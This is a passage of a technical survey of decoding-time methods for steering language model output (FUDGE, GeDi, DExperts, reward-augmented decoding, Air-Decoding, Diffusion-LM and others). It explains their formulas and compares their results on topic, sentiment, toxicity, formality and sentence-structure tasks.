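A coherent target can strengthen the attribute, for example by multiplying p(x) by the cube of p(a|x). The correct forecast for that target is the average of the cubes over all continuations, but FUDGE with a power of 3 uses the cube of the average. If every finished text is clearly either formal or informal, p(a|x) is always 1 or 0. Cubing leaves those values unchanged, so the correct next-token probabilities stay at 70%, 4% and 26%.

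Yang and Klein point out that changing the strength is easy but departs from their derivation, and they did not change it in their poetry and translation experiments. A related problem affects the later method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which adds the forecast itself, multiplied by a chosen strength, to each logit. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) that it is not clear that this method samples from any natural distribution over whole texts, even with perfect forecasts.

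### Training on unfinished texts

To train a future discriminator, Yang and Klein cut each labeled text off at every possible point and give every prefix the label of the complete text. In the example on their code page, the positive review "This movie is great!" yields the training pairs ("This", positive), ("This movie", positive), ("This movie is", positive) and so on.

The first of these pairs is useful even though "This" can begin any review. The training data contains "This" many times, with both labels, so the output that minimises the discriminator's training error is the share of those texts that turned out positive. That share is the forecast FUDGE needs.

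The forecast is right for the base model only if the training texts continue the way the base model would. Suppose that 20% of the texts beginning with "Hey" are formal in the labelled collection, but only 2% are in the base model's own writing. The discriminator will then overestimate the probability that a text beginning with "Hey" will be formal by a factor of ten. Zhao and colleagues show that the prefixes can come from anywhere, but the continuations must come from the base model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* includes the same condition in its theorem about FUDGE.

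Yang and Klein largely met this condition for poetry and topics, where they trained the discriminators on 10 million passages written by GPT-2. They did not meet it for formality, where they used human-labeled sentences.

Even with suitable data, forecasting from a prefix is difficult. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, argue that the discriminator must implicitly predict both what the base model is likely to write next and whether that text will have the attribute. They consider such a discriminator hard to train reliably, especially for rare attributes.

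FUDGE's discriminators are LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text one token at a time, and they are much smaller than GPT-2. Running one for all 50,257 tokens at every step would still take a lot of computation, so FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens that the base model considers most likely and gives all others probability zero. In the topic experiment, the main measure of success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so considering more than 200 seems to add little.

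In the poetry and topic experiments, FUDGE adds the forecasts, then applies a second filter by sampling only from the ten highest-scoring tokens. A token that ranks 150th under the base model can therefore still be chosen if its forecast is good enough.

The discriminator must also use the base model's tokenizer, because it has to give a forecast for each of that model's tokens. Users can switch to a larger model with the same tokenizer without retraining the discriminator, but its forecasts may be less accurate because they will still describe how the old model would have continued the text.

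Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, because the forecasts are approximate and the limit of 200 candidate tokens may exclude the ones it needs. They suggest that generating several texts and selecting among them could improve quality, but they did not test this thoroughly.

### Combining several attributes

FUDGE can steer towards several attributes at once by adding up the log-forecasts of their discriminators:

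new logit of w = old logit of w + log p(a₁ | prefix + w) + log p(a₂ | prefix + w) + …

Each discriminator can be trained separately, and a user can add or remove one at any time. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the formula assumes that the attributes are independent given the prefix and the candidate token.

Suppose half of the possible continuations of a line would rhyme and half would end a sentence. FUDGE treats the two properties as independent, so it estimates that a quarter of the continuations would do both. The true share could be anything from zero to a half. This error disappears when the probabilities are rescaled if it is the same factor for every candidate token, but it distorts the choice of token when the attributes are more closely linked after some tokens than after others.

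Yang and Klein expected metre, rhyme and sentence endings to be roughly independent, but acknowledged that this assumption may be less accurate for words on the same topic. Other attributes can conflict directly. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a toxicity attribute also carries a slightly negative sentiment, so it works against a request for positive replies when the two are combined by a simple sum.

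### Completing Shakespeare's couplets

The first experiment tested whether FUDGE could satisfy a strict poetic form. Yang and Klein took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had GPT-2, in the same size used for the PPLM experiments, write the second. The new line had to rhyme with the first, end a sentence and be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables with the stress on every second one). A program checked all three requirements against a pronouncing dictionary.

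FUDGE used one discriminator for each of the three requirements. The discriminators for rhyme and sentence endings also received the number of syllables left, and the one for rhyme received the required sound. All three were trained on the GPT-2 passages, which contained almost no correct couplets.

Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with unsteered GPT-2, with a GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on similar data with labels for the three requirements, and with PPLM using its own versions of the three predictors. They also ran Shakespeare's original lines through the checker. The grammar score in the table is the average probability, according to a separate classifier, that a line is grammatical.

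| Writer | Lines meeting all three requirements | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0% | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 21% | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded more than twice as often as fine-tuning, a difference far too large to be due to chance. One successful line completes a couplet whose first line ends in "fear": "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The line has seven syllables up to "That's", so writing "clear" next would have put the rhyme too early, on the eighth syllable. The two syllables of "pretty" moved it to the tenth.

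Shakespeare's score mostly shows how narrow the checker was. About a fifth of Shakespeare's lines contain a word missing from the dictionary. Others use loose rhymes, such as "one" and "alone", or need "flattery" to be read as two syllables. Yang and Klein included Shakespeare as a joke and say that FUDGE's lines are not nearly as good.

Yang and Klein found that PPLM, which scored zero, had very poor predictors for metre and rhyme. They hypothesise that GPT-2's last hidden layer, which these predictors read, does not contain information about sound in an easily extractable form. FUDGE's discriminators read the text itself. If they are right, PPLM's score reflects its predictors more than it reflects steering by gradient, because no method can steer towards rhyme using a predictor that doesn't detect it. Yang and Klein did not test PPLM with a better predictor.

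When FUDGE failed, it usually missed the rhyme or didn't end the sentence on the tenth syllable. It also tended to overuse punctuation, as in a line that ended "and for love's,.... I,." Even a line with the right form could be close to nonsense, such as "(I will be here to see her) let my sweet." None of the three discriminators checked whether the sentence made sense.

Yang and Klein point out that a system that ruled out every word that broke the metre or rhyme could have scored 100%. They wanted a method that would also work for attributes such as topic and formality, where a single word rarely breaks a rule.

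### Writing on a topic

For the second experiment, Yang and Klein reused the topics, word lists and openings from the PPLM experiments. Each method again generated 420 passages, this time of 80 tokens each.

Here the discriminator receives a prefix and a word, and forecasts whether the word will appear in the rest of the passage. One discriminator can handle any word list, so a user can steer towards a new topic without further training, as with PPLM's word lists.

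An on-topic passage does not have to contain every word on the list, so Yang and Klein imagined picking a few at random and requiring only those to appear. For a list of N words, the amount they add to a token's logit is

(λ/N) × [ log p(word 1 appears) + … + log p(word N appears) ]

FUDGE tries several values of λ, the number of words that should appear, on a separate list of fantasy words and sets it to 4. For the 18-word space list, each log-forecast therefore has a weight of 4/18, or about 0.22.

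In practice, λ sets the strength of control. On the fantasy list, setting λ to 4 produced only 0.28 listed words per passage. The formula is another departure from Bayes' rule, which would average the probabilities, rather than their logs, over the possible selections of words.

To measure success automatically, Yang and Klein made a second list for each topic by finding a closely related word for each word on the original list. They counted how many different words from the second list appeared in each passage and averaged the counts. A score of 0.59 therefore means that passages contained an average of 0.59 of these words, not that 59% of passages were on topic. To judge whether passages were on topic, they had three people compare each FUDGE passage with a rival passage for topic and fluency, as in the PPLM experiments.

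| Method | Related topic words per passage | Judged on topic | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.22 | 16% | 4.11 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 24% | 3.95 |
| Weighted decoding with a fixed bonus | 0.14 | 49% | 2.50 |
| PPLM without reranking | 0.48 | 45% | 4.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 74–78% | 4.16–4.30 |

FUDGE has a range of scores because people judged it again in each comparison. In the comparison with PPLM, FUDGE was on topic 74% of the time and PPLM 45%, with fluency scores of 4.16 and 4.05. PPLM's topic score is close to its developers' own result, as expected, because Yang and Klein evaluated the passages that the developers had provided. Even PPLM's earlier score with reranking was well below FUDGE's, though it came from different judges.

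FUDGE's lead over PPLM is less clear in the automatic score, where the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The second word list contains only a small sample of the words that can make a passage relevant, so human judgement is probably more reliable.

Weighted decoding shows how misleading the automatic measures can be. It often got stuck on words from the original list, and one passage about politics repeated the word "imports" until the length limit. People marked about half of its passages as on topic but found them hard to read. Yang and Klein measured its perplexity as 33.8 with an early GPT model, better than FUDGE's 40.7, but as 7,802 with a different language model, Transformer-XL.

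Increasing λ from 4 to 8 raised FUDGE's automatic score from 0.59 to 0.76, but perplexity rose from 40.7 to 56.5. At the standard setting, some passages strayed from the topic. For example, given the opening "It has been shown" and the topic of space, GPT-2 wrote about using a laser to kill cells.

FUDGE generated all 420 passages in about 15 minutes on one graphics card, while PPLM took a few hours. FUDGE is faster because it uses only output scores, which avoids PPLM's repeated backward passes. The 15 minutes do not include producing the 10 million training passages or training the discriminator, but that work only has to be done once.

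### Making translations more formal

In the third experiment, the base model was a translation system called Marian. Yang and Klein had it translate transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into English, and used FUDGE to make the English more formal. They trained the discriminator on English sentences about entertainment and music, labeled for formality. Its input never included the Spanish, so the method assumes that formality is independent of what the speaker said.

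Yang and Klein used BLEU to check whether the translations kept the meaning of the original. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations, which here came from a cleaned-up version of the transcripts that none of the systems were trained on. A separate classifier, trained on sentences about family and relationships, estimated the probability that each translation was formal.

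Yang and Klein tested Marian as released and after fine-tuning it on similar conversations. For comparison, they passed Marian's translations through a second model that rewrites informal sentences in a formal style.

| System | BLEU, Marian as released | Formality | BLEU, Marian fine-tuned | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian alone | 16.98 | 0.45 | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| Marian and a rewriting model | 7.87 | 0.96 | 9.63 | 0.97 |
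| Marian with PPLM | not tested | not tested | 21.94 | 0.40 |
| Marian with FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 | 22.18 | 0.48 |

FUDGE raised formality by only 0.06 to 0.07, but without reducing BLEU. The rewriting model produced almost perfectly formal English that had often lost the meaning of the original. PPLM had no useful effect and was awkward to set up. Its predictor uses the hidden states of the translation model, which needs a Spanish sentence as input, so Yang and Klein first had to machine-translate the labelled English sentences into Spanish.

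Many of FUDGE's changes were small. It often just corrected capitalization or punctuation, as when "that was what you had to do" became "That was what you had to do". Sometimes it removed a hesitation, changing "Ah, in my, in England, for example" to "Ah, in England, for example".

Formality is the only attribute for which the discriminator's training texts did not come from the base model, and Meng and colleagues think this limited FUDGE's performance. They repeated the task with their own method, NADO, which trains a similar forecaster on translations sampled from Marian. Using Marian as released, NADO scored about 21 BLEU, compared with FUDGE's 17.96, and between 0.52 and 0.54 for formality.

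The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. NADO's forecaster also takes the Spanish sentence as input and is trained to keep its forecasts consistent from one token to the next. Either difference could account for part of the improvement. Meng and colleagues also warn that the formality classifier may reward superficial changes, such as removing "uh" or replacing "gonna".

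## GeDi, DExperts and later discriminators, 2020 to 2026

FUDGE has to run its classifier separately on every candidate token, so it scores only 200 of them at each step. A classifier like BERT would require even more computation. Later words change how it represents earlier ones, so it can't reuse earlier results and has to process the whole text again for each candidate.

### GeDi: a classifier made from a language model

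A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a single run. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, which appeared a few months before FUDGE, used this property to build a fast classifier. They fine-tuned a small model on labelled texts with a code at the start of each one, as in CTRL. For sentiment, the codes stand for "positive" and "negative". At each step, the small model runs once with each code, and Bayes' rule combines the two predictions:

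P(positive | text) = P(positive) × p(text | positive) / [ P(positive) × p(text | positive) + P(negative) × p(text | negative) ]

Here "text" means the prefix plus one candidate token. The small model has already calculated the earlier tokens' probabilities, so two runs are enough to score the whole vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten thousand times less computation than running a classifier on every candidate.

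If the small model were perfect, the result would be a forecast like FUDGE's, but based on how the labelled texts continue rather than how the base model would continue the text.

GeDi then multiplies the base model's probabilities by this score, raised to a power ω that sets the control strength:

new probability of w ∝ p(w | prefix) × P(positive | prefix + w)^ω

GeDi removes many of the tokens with low scores. Krause and colleagues adjust the score for the length of the text, which they found more reliable when lengths vary. They also train the small model partly as a classifier, since a model that predicts text well may not be good at telling two classes apart.

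Using two codes also removes unwanted biases learned from the training data. A model trained on film reviews favours words like "cinematic" under both codes, so this preference cancels out. Raters thought 61% of passages resembled film reviews when the small model wrote positive text by itself, but only 2% did when it steered GPT-2 XL.

In the main test, a guide model with 345 million parameters steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, as it continued the openings of 50 book chapters. Raters scored the tone from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

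| Method | Tone, steered positive | Tone, steered negative | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 3.18 | 3.18 | 0.060 |
| CTRL | 2.86 | 2.90 | not reported |
| PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 | 3.116 |
| GeDi | 3.65 | 1.98 | 0.095 |

GeDi was about 33 times faster than PPLM. Its lead was much clearer in negative tone than in positive tone, where it was small for a test with 50 passages.

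In a separate test, GeDi reduced average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a three-point scale without making the writing worse. A guide trained on only four news topics could steer towards new ones, such as "space" or "climate", when given the topic word. This worked well after short, neutral openings but less well after longer ones.

### DExperts: adding the difference between two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also compare two small language models, but they skip the conversion into a class probability. An expert model learns from text with the desired attribute, and an anti-expert learns from text with the opposite one. DExperts adds the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

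new logits = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the control strength. This is the same as multiplying each token's base probability by (p⁺/p⁻)ᵅ and rescaling.

The soup example shows how this differs from GeDi. Suppose that the text so far favours neither sentiment, that both methods have a control strength of 1, and that the small models give these probabilities:

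| Token | Base model | Positive model | Negative model | After GeDi | After DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 66.5% | 40% | 45% | 67.6% | 41.9% |
| cold | 24.5% | 20% | 50% | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| superb | 9.0% | 40% | 5% | 17.3% | 51.1% |

"Superb" is eight times as likely under the positive model as under the negative one. GeDi converts this ratio into a class probability of 89%, less than twice the 47% for "hot". DExperts uses the full ratio, so it boosts "superb" nine times as much as "hot". GeDi can steer as strongly by raising the class probability to a higher power, ω. At ω = 5, "superb" would reach 76%.

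DExperts limits the damage by removing unlikely tokens before it adds the difference. In the experiments, it kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the base model's probability. The experts can change the probabilities of the remaining tokens but can't restore the removed ones.

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 harmless prompts that can lead GPT-2 to write something toxic. Each method generated 25 continuations per prompt, and Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, scored them. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was slow.

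| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert by itself was barely less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the anti-expert. Both models can be small. When they were about a sixth the size of GPT-2 Large, the toxic share was 11.8%. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match GeDi's toxicity scores.

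Liu and colleagues tested sentiment control on neutral prompts and on prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. DExperts produced positive continuations for 94.5% of the neutral prompts and 36.4% of the negative ones, compared with 86.0% and 26.8% for GeDi. Steering away from a negative anti-expert was rarely enough on its own, producing positive continuations for only 4.4% of the negative prompts.

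The developers reported these results themselves. When Lorandi and Belz rechecked published results under common test conditions in 2026, most were weaker.

### Reward-augmented decoding: reusing earlier computation

*Reward-Augmented Decoding*, a 2023 paper by Deng and Raffel, returns to a classifier that scores candidates one at a time. It reduces the computation by using a one-directional transformer, in which a token's representation doesn't depend on later tokens. The classifier can therefore store the representations of earlier tokens and reuse them for each candidate. For a text of 100 tokens with 20 candidates per step, it processes 2,000 tokens, compared with 101,000 if it reprocessed all the preceding text for each candidate.

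The classifier is a reward model, a version of GPT-2 Small that outputs a score ρ between 0 and 1. As in FUDGE, it learns to predict the label of the complete text from each prefix, though longer prefixes count for more in training. The method adds the score to each candidate's logit:

new logit of w = old logit of w + β × ρ(prefix + w)

This method adds the score itself, multiplied by the control strength β, whereas FUDGE adds the logarithm of its forecast. If β is 30, scoring 0.1 higher than another candidate multiplies a candidate's odds against it by about 20.

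Deng and Raffel estimated the total computation per token for each method, where 1 means ordinary generation:

| Method | Steering GPT-2 Large | Steering LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM, one update per token | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 3.4 | 1.03 |

Reward-augmented decoding uses at least as much compute as GeDi or DExperts, but all three add almost nothing to the total when the base model is large. PPLM's relative overhead stays the same as the base model grows, because PPLM runs that model several times.

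Deng and Raffel repeated the toxicity test of Liu and colleagues, using 20 candidates per step:

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, β = 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, β = 30 | 2.6% | 12.7 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, β = 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
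| Reward-augmented decoding, β = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

The toxicity figure for DExperts was 12.8% in 2021 and 2.1% here, apparently for the same texts. Perspective API had changed in the meantime, so toxicity scores from different years are not comparable.

The perplexity comparison also favours the new method, because it chose among only 20 likely tokens while the older methods chose among more. A narrower choice lowers perplexity. With 50 candidates and β at 30, the new method's perplexity rose from 12.7 to 17.3, still well below that of DExperts.

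The same small reward model also worked on LLaMA 65B, though less well. At β = 200, LLaMA's toxic share fell from 21.5% to 5.5%, while GPT-2 Large's fell to 0.2%. Deng and Raffel suspect that the different tokenizers caused the gap. LLaMA splits words differently from GPT-2, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar token sequences.

### Too much control

Raising β from 10 to 300 almost eliminated toxic text but raised perplexity by more than half and made the wording less varied. This trade-off occurs in all forms of weighted decoding. The log-odds between two tokens are the base model's log-odds plus the control strength times the difference in the attribute model's scores. The base model's term stays fixed as the control strength increases, so the attribute model's term eventually determines the choice of token almost entirely. The attribute model can identify a positive word but may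 not detect whether it fits the sentence.

Liu and colleagues found that fluency declined gradually as they raised α. They stopped at 3.2, where further increases began to reduce fluency more for a smaller gain in sentiment.

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a more sudden decline, which they named attribute collapse. Past a certain control strength, the text quickly becomes unusable. One negative sample from DExperts repeated variations of "waste of my time", and a positive one from GeDi repeatedly mentioned "Graceland blues". The decline may have been more sudden than the gradual one because Zhong and colleagues allowed the 200 most likely tokens at every step, a looser limit than Liu and colleagues used.

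They trace the problem to words that have little to do with the attribute. Suppose the text so far is "The painting" and the user wants a positive review. The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. GeDi's formula scores "good" at 0.909 and "of" at 0.375. With a high control strength, GeDi favors "good" over "of", even though "good" makes no sense after "The painting".

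Air-Decoding makes the scores more even by replacing each probability p from the two attribute models with −1/ln(p) before applying Bayes' rule. The scores become 0.667 for "good" and 0.461 for "of". Each attribute model is a copy of the base model with a short trained prefix, a set of extra internal values that acts like an opening prompt. Training used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film reviews.

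Zhong and colleagues compared the methods on PPLM's sentiment openings. A separate classifier measured accuracy, and human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

GeDi's high accuracy is misleading here because raters found much of its text hard to read. The settings probably contributed to its poor fluency. Krause and colleagues had always chosen the most probable token and penalised repetition, and their raters found the steered text about as well written as ordinary GPT-2 text.

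It is less clear why Air-Decoding works. The experiment used a control strength of 140, which raises each score to the 140th power. In the "painting" example, this would favour "good" over "of" by a factor of about 10⁵⁴ with the original scores and 10²² with the adjusted ones, and either factor would far outweigh the base model's probabilities. Zhong and colleagues say they have not established the reason for the improvement. They did find that, at high strength, about 10% of the top 200 tokens after steering also ranked in the top 200 of both the base model and the attribute model, compared with 1% without the adjustment.

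### Changing the strength at each step

A fixed control strength also does not adjust for how many words could plausibly come next. A sentence may require a particular preposition but allow dozens of adjectives. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) measures this freedom with entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. It reports an average entropy of 3.04 for prepositions and 5.00 for adjectives in a small chatbot model.

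ECO Decoding calculates one entropy for the base model's probabilities and another for the attribute classifier's scores, using only the leading candidates. Each entropy e sets a weight:

weight = 1 + 1/(1 + e)

The method raises the base model's probability to the power of the base model's weight, and the attribute score to the power of λ times the classifier's weight, where λ is the steering strength the user chooses. The base model's weight rises when its probability is concentrated on a few tokens, which weakens the steering, while the classifier's weight rises when it scores some tokens much higher than others, which strengthens it. Both weights lie between 1 and 2, so the ratio of the classifier's exponent to the base model's stays between λ/2 and 2λ.

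Shin and colleagues tested the method on everyday conversations, steering replies towards emotions such as happiness or anger. They added it to FUDGE and to two later methods, Director and DASC. Director replaces the separate classifier with a second output layer on the language model, which scores the whole vocabulary for the attribute in one run. DASC does something similar with fewer parameters. For a fair comparison, they tuned λ so that each version's grammar score matched that of the unsteered model.

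| Method and base model | Right emotion, fixed strength | Right emotion, ECO Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, 176 million parameters | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Director, 176 million | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| DASC, 176 million | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Director, 1.1 billion | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| Director, Llama 2 with 7 billion | 75.4% | 75.7% |

The gains nearly disappear with larger models. With Llama 2, ECO Decoding produced three more correct replies out of 1,286, and asking the model for the emotion, without steering, scored 76.3%. However, on a second set of conversations, ECO Decoding raised Llama 2's emotion accuracy from 65.7% to 68.5%. When the replies had to match both an emotion and a type of speech act, such as a question, emotion accuracy rose from 59.6% to 65.8%. Three human raters also preferred the small model's ECO replies, scoring their emotional accuracy at 3.19 out of 5, up from 2.82.

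The best balance between control and fluency also depends on the task in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), changing positive text to negative succeeded at least 99.4% of the time at every setting tested, so it was best to put more weight on fluency. Changing negative text to positive succeeded at most 40.2% of the time and needed more weight on control.

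### Steering with word counts

Training even a small attribute model takes some work. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried to copy a writing style using only counts of words and short phrases. An n-gram model estimates the next token from how often it followed the previous one or two tokens in a collection of texts. Ahmed built such models from *Don Quixote*, 200,000 news headlines and 200,000 scientific abstracts, then used them to steer TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

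new logit of w = old logit of w + λ × [ 0.1 × log p₁(w) + 0.3 × log p₂(w) + 0.6 × log p₃(w) ]

Here p₁ is the token's overall frequency in the collection, p₂ is its frequency after the previous token, and p₃ is its frequency after the previous two tokens. The method changes only the logits of tokens that appear in the count tables for the current context.

Ahmed tested 14 values of λ from 0 to 1 on 20 prompts. Only *Don Quixote* with λ at 0.1 clearly worked. Perplexity under the style model fell from 4,751 to 3,578, meaning the text was closer to the book's style, and perplexity under TinyLlama fell from 43.4 to 21.1. With the headlines and abstracts, every value above zero made the style match worse. Strong steering towards headlines pushed perplexity under TinyLlama above 25,000, and some texts repeated themselves, such as a film script in which a character says "You're welcome" over and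 over. Asking TinyLlama to write in the style of Cervantes worked much better than any value of λ.

Ahmed's explanation is that the n-gram model uses only the two previous tokens and therefore favors words that don't fit the wider context. The formula may also be part of the problem. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the formula lowers the logits of words found in the style collection and leaves unseen words unchanged. If the code follows the published formula, the steering moves the model away from the style, which would explain why the share of generated tokens among the most common in the headlines fell from 82.6% to 45.4% as λ rose from 0 to 0.9. DExperts avoids this problem by subtracting a second model's logits, which lets typical words gain. Ahmed's results therefore show that this formula is fragile, but they provide little evidence about whether word counts could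 work with a better one.

### A satisfied classifier and unchanged text

All these methods assume that text with a high attribute score actually has the attribute. *The Illusion of Control*, published in August 2026, describes a case where this assumption fails completely. Its experiments use concept-bottleneck models, which represent the desired attributes as a short list of numbers, called a concept code, that controls how a language model writes. Classifiers predict each attribute from the code, so an obvious way to steer is classifier inversion, which adjusts the code until every classifier predicts the right label.

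The researchers tried it on restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, the type of cuisine and the tense. The adjustment satisfied the classifiers attached to the code. But when separate classifiers evaluated the finished reviews, the average accuracy across the four attributes was 41.5% to 46.9% for the four models tested. Random guessing would score about 42.5%. Some outputs repeated the same words, and others read well but were not restaurant reviews.

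The adjusted codes were three to seven times as far from the training data as codes that worked. The procedure did not keep them close to codes that the language model had learned to use. Adding a penalty for moving too far raised accuracy to 57.4% with GPT-2 and 52.8% with a LLaMA model. Predicting the average code of real reviews with the requested labels, without adjustment, gave higher accuracy, at 67.7% and 81.7% respectively on combinations of attributes seen in training.

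The researchers limit their conclusion to concept-bottleneck models. GeDi, DExperts and the other token-level methods have some protection against this failure because they score actual words and combine those scores with the base model's probabilities. PPLM is closer to classifier inversion because it also follows a classifier's gradient, though it has safeguards for fluency.

Token-level steering can still fail when a text needs several attributes at once. *The Illusion of Control* cites 2024 measurements on the same kind of reviews. On a combination of attributes absent from the training data, PPLM scored 42.5% and FUDGE 41.7%, about what random guessing would achieve, while CTRL scored 68.3%.

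## Sentence structure: what token-by-token steering misses, and the repairs tried since 2022

A text meant to be about space can miss several chances to mention it and still end up on topic, but one wrong word can make a required sentence structure impossible. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) argues that PPLM, FUDGE and similar methods work for simple attributes such as sentiment and topic but fail when a user specifies the structure of a sentence. It attributes this partly to the base models, which write from left to right and cannot revise earlier words. If that were the whole explanation, a better classifier would not help.

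### Is left-to-right writing the obstacle?

PPLM's objective covers only the next token, so an update can raise the score and still leave no way to finish the sentence as required. PPLM also never changes a token after drawing it.

FUDGE's discriminator does look ahead, but a short prefix reveals little about the sentence's final structure. Linguists describe that structure with a parse tree, which groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. In "The old man sleeps", the first three words form a noun phrase. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb and the first noun phrase is only "The old". A classifier given only "The old man" cannot determine which tree the full sentence will have.

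In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) trained a parser, based on GPT-2 Large, that labels each word using only the words up to that point. Its trees had an F1 score of 68.8, where F1 measures how well the phrases in two trees agree and 100 is a perfect match. A parser of the same design that reads the whole sentence first scored 95.4, but it is based on BERT, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap.

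However, FUDGE would not need to go back and change earlier words if its forecasts were perfect. Its formula would then be exact, whether the target was a parse tree or a sentiment. Even imperfect forecasts can help it steer toward a goal a few words ahead, as they did with rhymes.

So the weakness lies in the estimates and not in the formula. Suppose that a base model is equally likely to begin a sentence with opening A or opening B, and that the user wants a structure that is rare after both:

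| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 50% | 50% |
| True chance of reaching the structure | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Classifier's estimate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability after steering with the true chances | 95% | 5% |
| Probability after steering with the classifier | 50% | 50% |

The classifier gives both openings the same estimate, 0.01, so the estimates cancel on rescaling and steering has no effect at the step where it matters most. Turning up the control strength would not help, because the estimates stay equal when raised to any power. Half of the texts continue from B, and later steps can only choose among its poor continuations. If later steering multiplied the odds of success by 20, about 15% of the texts would have the required structure, compared with 28% if steering had chosen the correct opening.

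A classifier can easily make such an error. Among 100 training texts with each opening, about two would succeed after A and probably none after B. There is a 13% chance that none would succeed after A either.

### Diffusion-LM: changing every word until the end

Li and colleagues tried a model that does not write from left to right. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into data in many small steps, a technique that had already worked well for images. Diffusion-LM represents each word as a list of numbers and starts with random numbers at every position in the sentence. It then steers as follows:

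1. The model removes a little of the noise from all positions at once.
2. A classifier, trained on such noisy representations, estimates how likely the sentence is to meet the target. For parse trees, the classifier is a parser.
3. Three gradient updates adjust the numbers to raise a combined score, λ × log p(new numbers | previous numbers) + log p(target | new numbers). The first term keeps the text fluent.
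4. After 200 rounds, the model replaces the numbers at each position with the most probable word.

The gradient updates resemble PPLM's, but here an early word can still change to suit a later one.

The researchers set five kinds of target. A sentence had to contain a given piece of information (such as Japanese food), follow a sequence of parts of speech, match a parse tree, have a given type of phrase at specified positions (a span), or come within two words of a given length. They took 200 targets of each kind and generated 50 sentences per target. They compared Diffusion-LM with FUDGE, PPLM and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for each task. The fine-tuned model either sampled its words or used beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.

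| Target | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned, sampling | Fine-tuned, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 9.9 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 72.5 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech | not tested | 27.0 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 93.0 |
| Parse tree (F1) | not tested | 17.9 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 76.4 |
| Span | not tested | 54.2 | 93.8 | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Length | not tested | 46.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 |

All figures except the F1 scores are percentages. The results give no direct evidence of how well PPLM controls sentence structure, because Li and colleagues left it out of the four structural tasks. PPLM's classifier has no information about word positions.

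Li and colleagues suggest that a single mistake ruins FUDGE's forecasts for parse trees and parts of speech, because the discriminator then gives every continuation a low probability. If those probabilities are about equal, they cancel, as in the example above, and the base model continues almost unsteered. In the paper's samples, FUDGE departs from the target after the first few words. For spans and lengths, Li and colleagues argue that the discriminator is hard to train because it must implicitly plan the rest of the sentence.

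Diffusion-LM could make up for a mistake. In one sample it wrote "family friendly Indian food", one word longer than the target allowed, but it also dropped a conjunction, which kept the following phrases in the right places. The fine-tuned model once wrote a name that was a word too short, which misaligned many of the later phrases.

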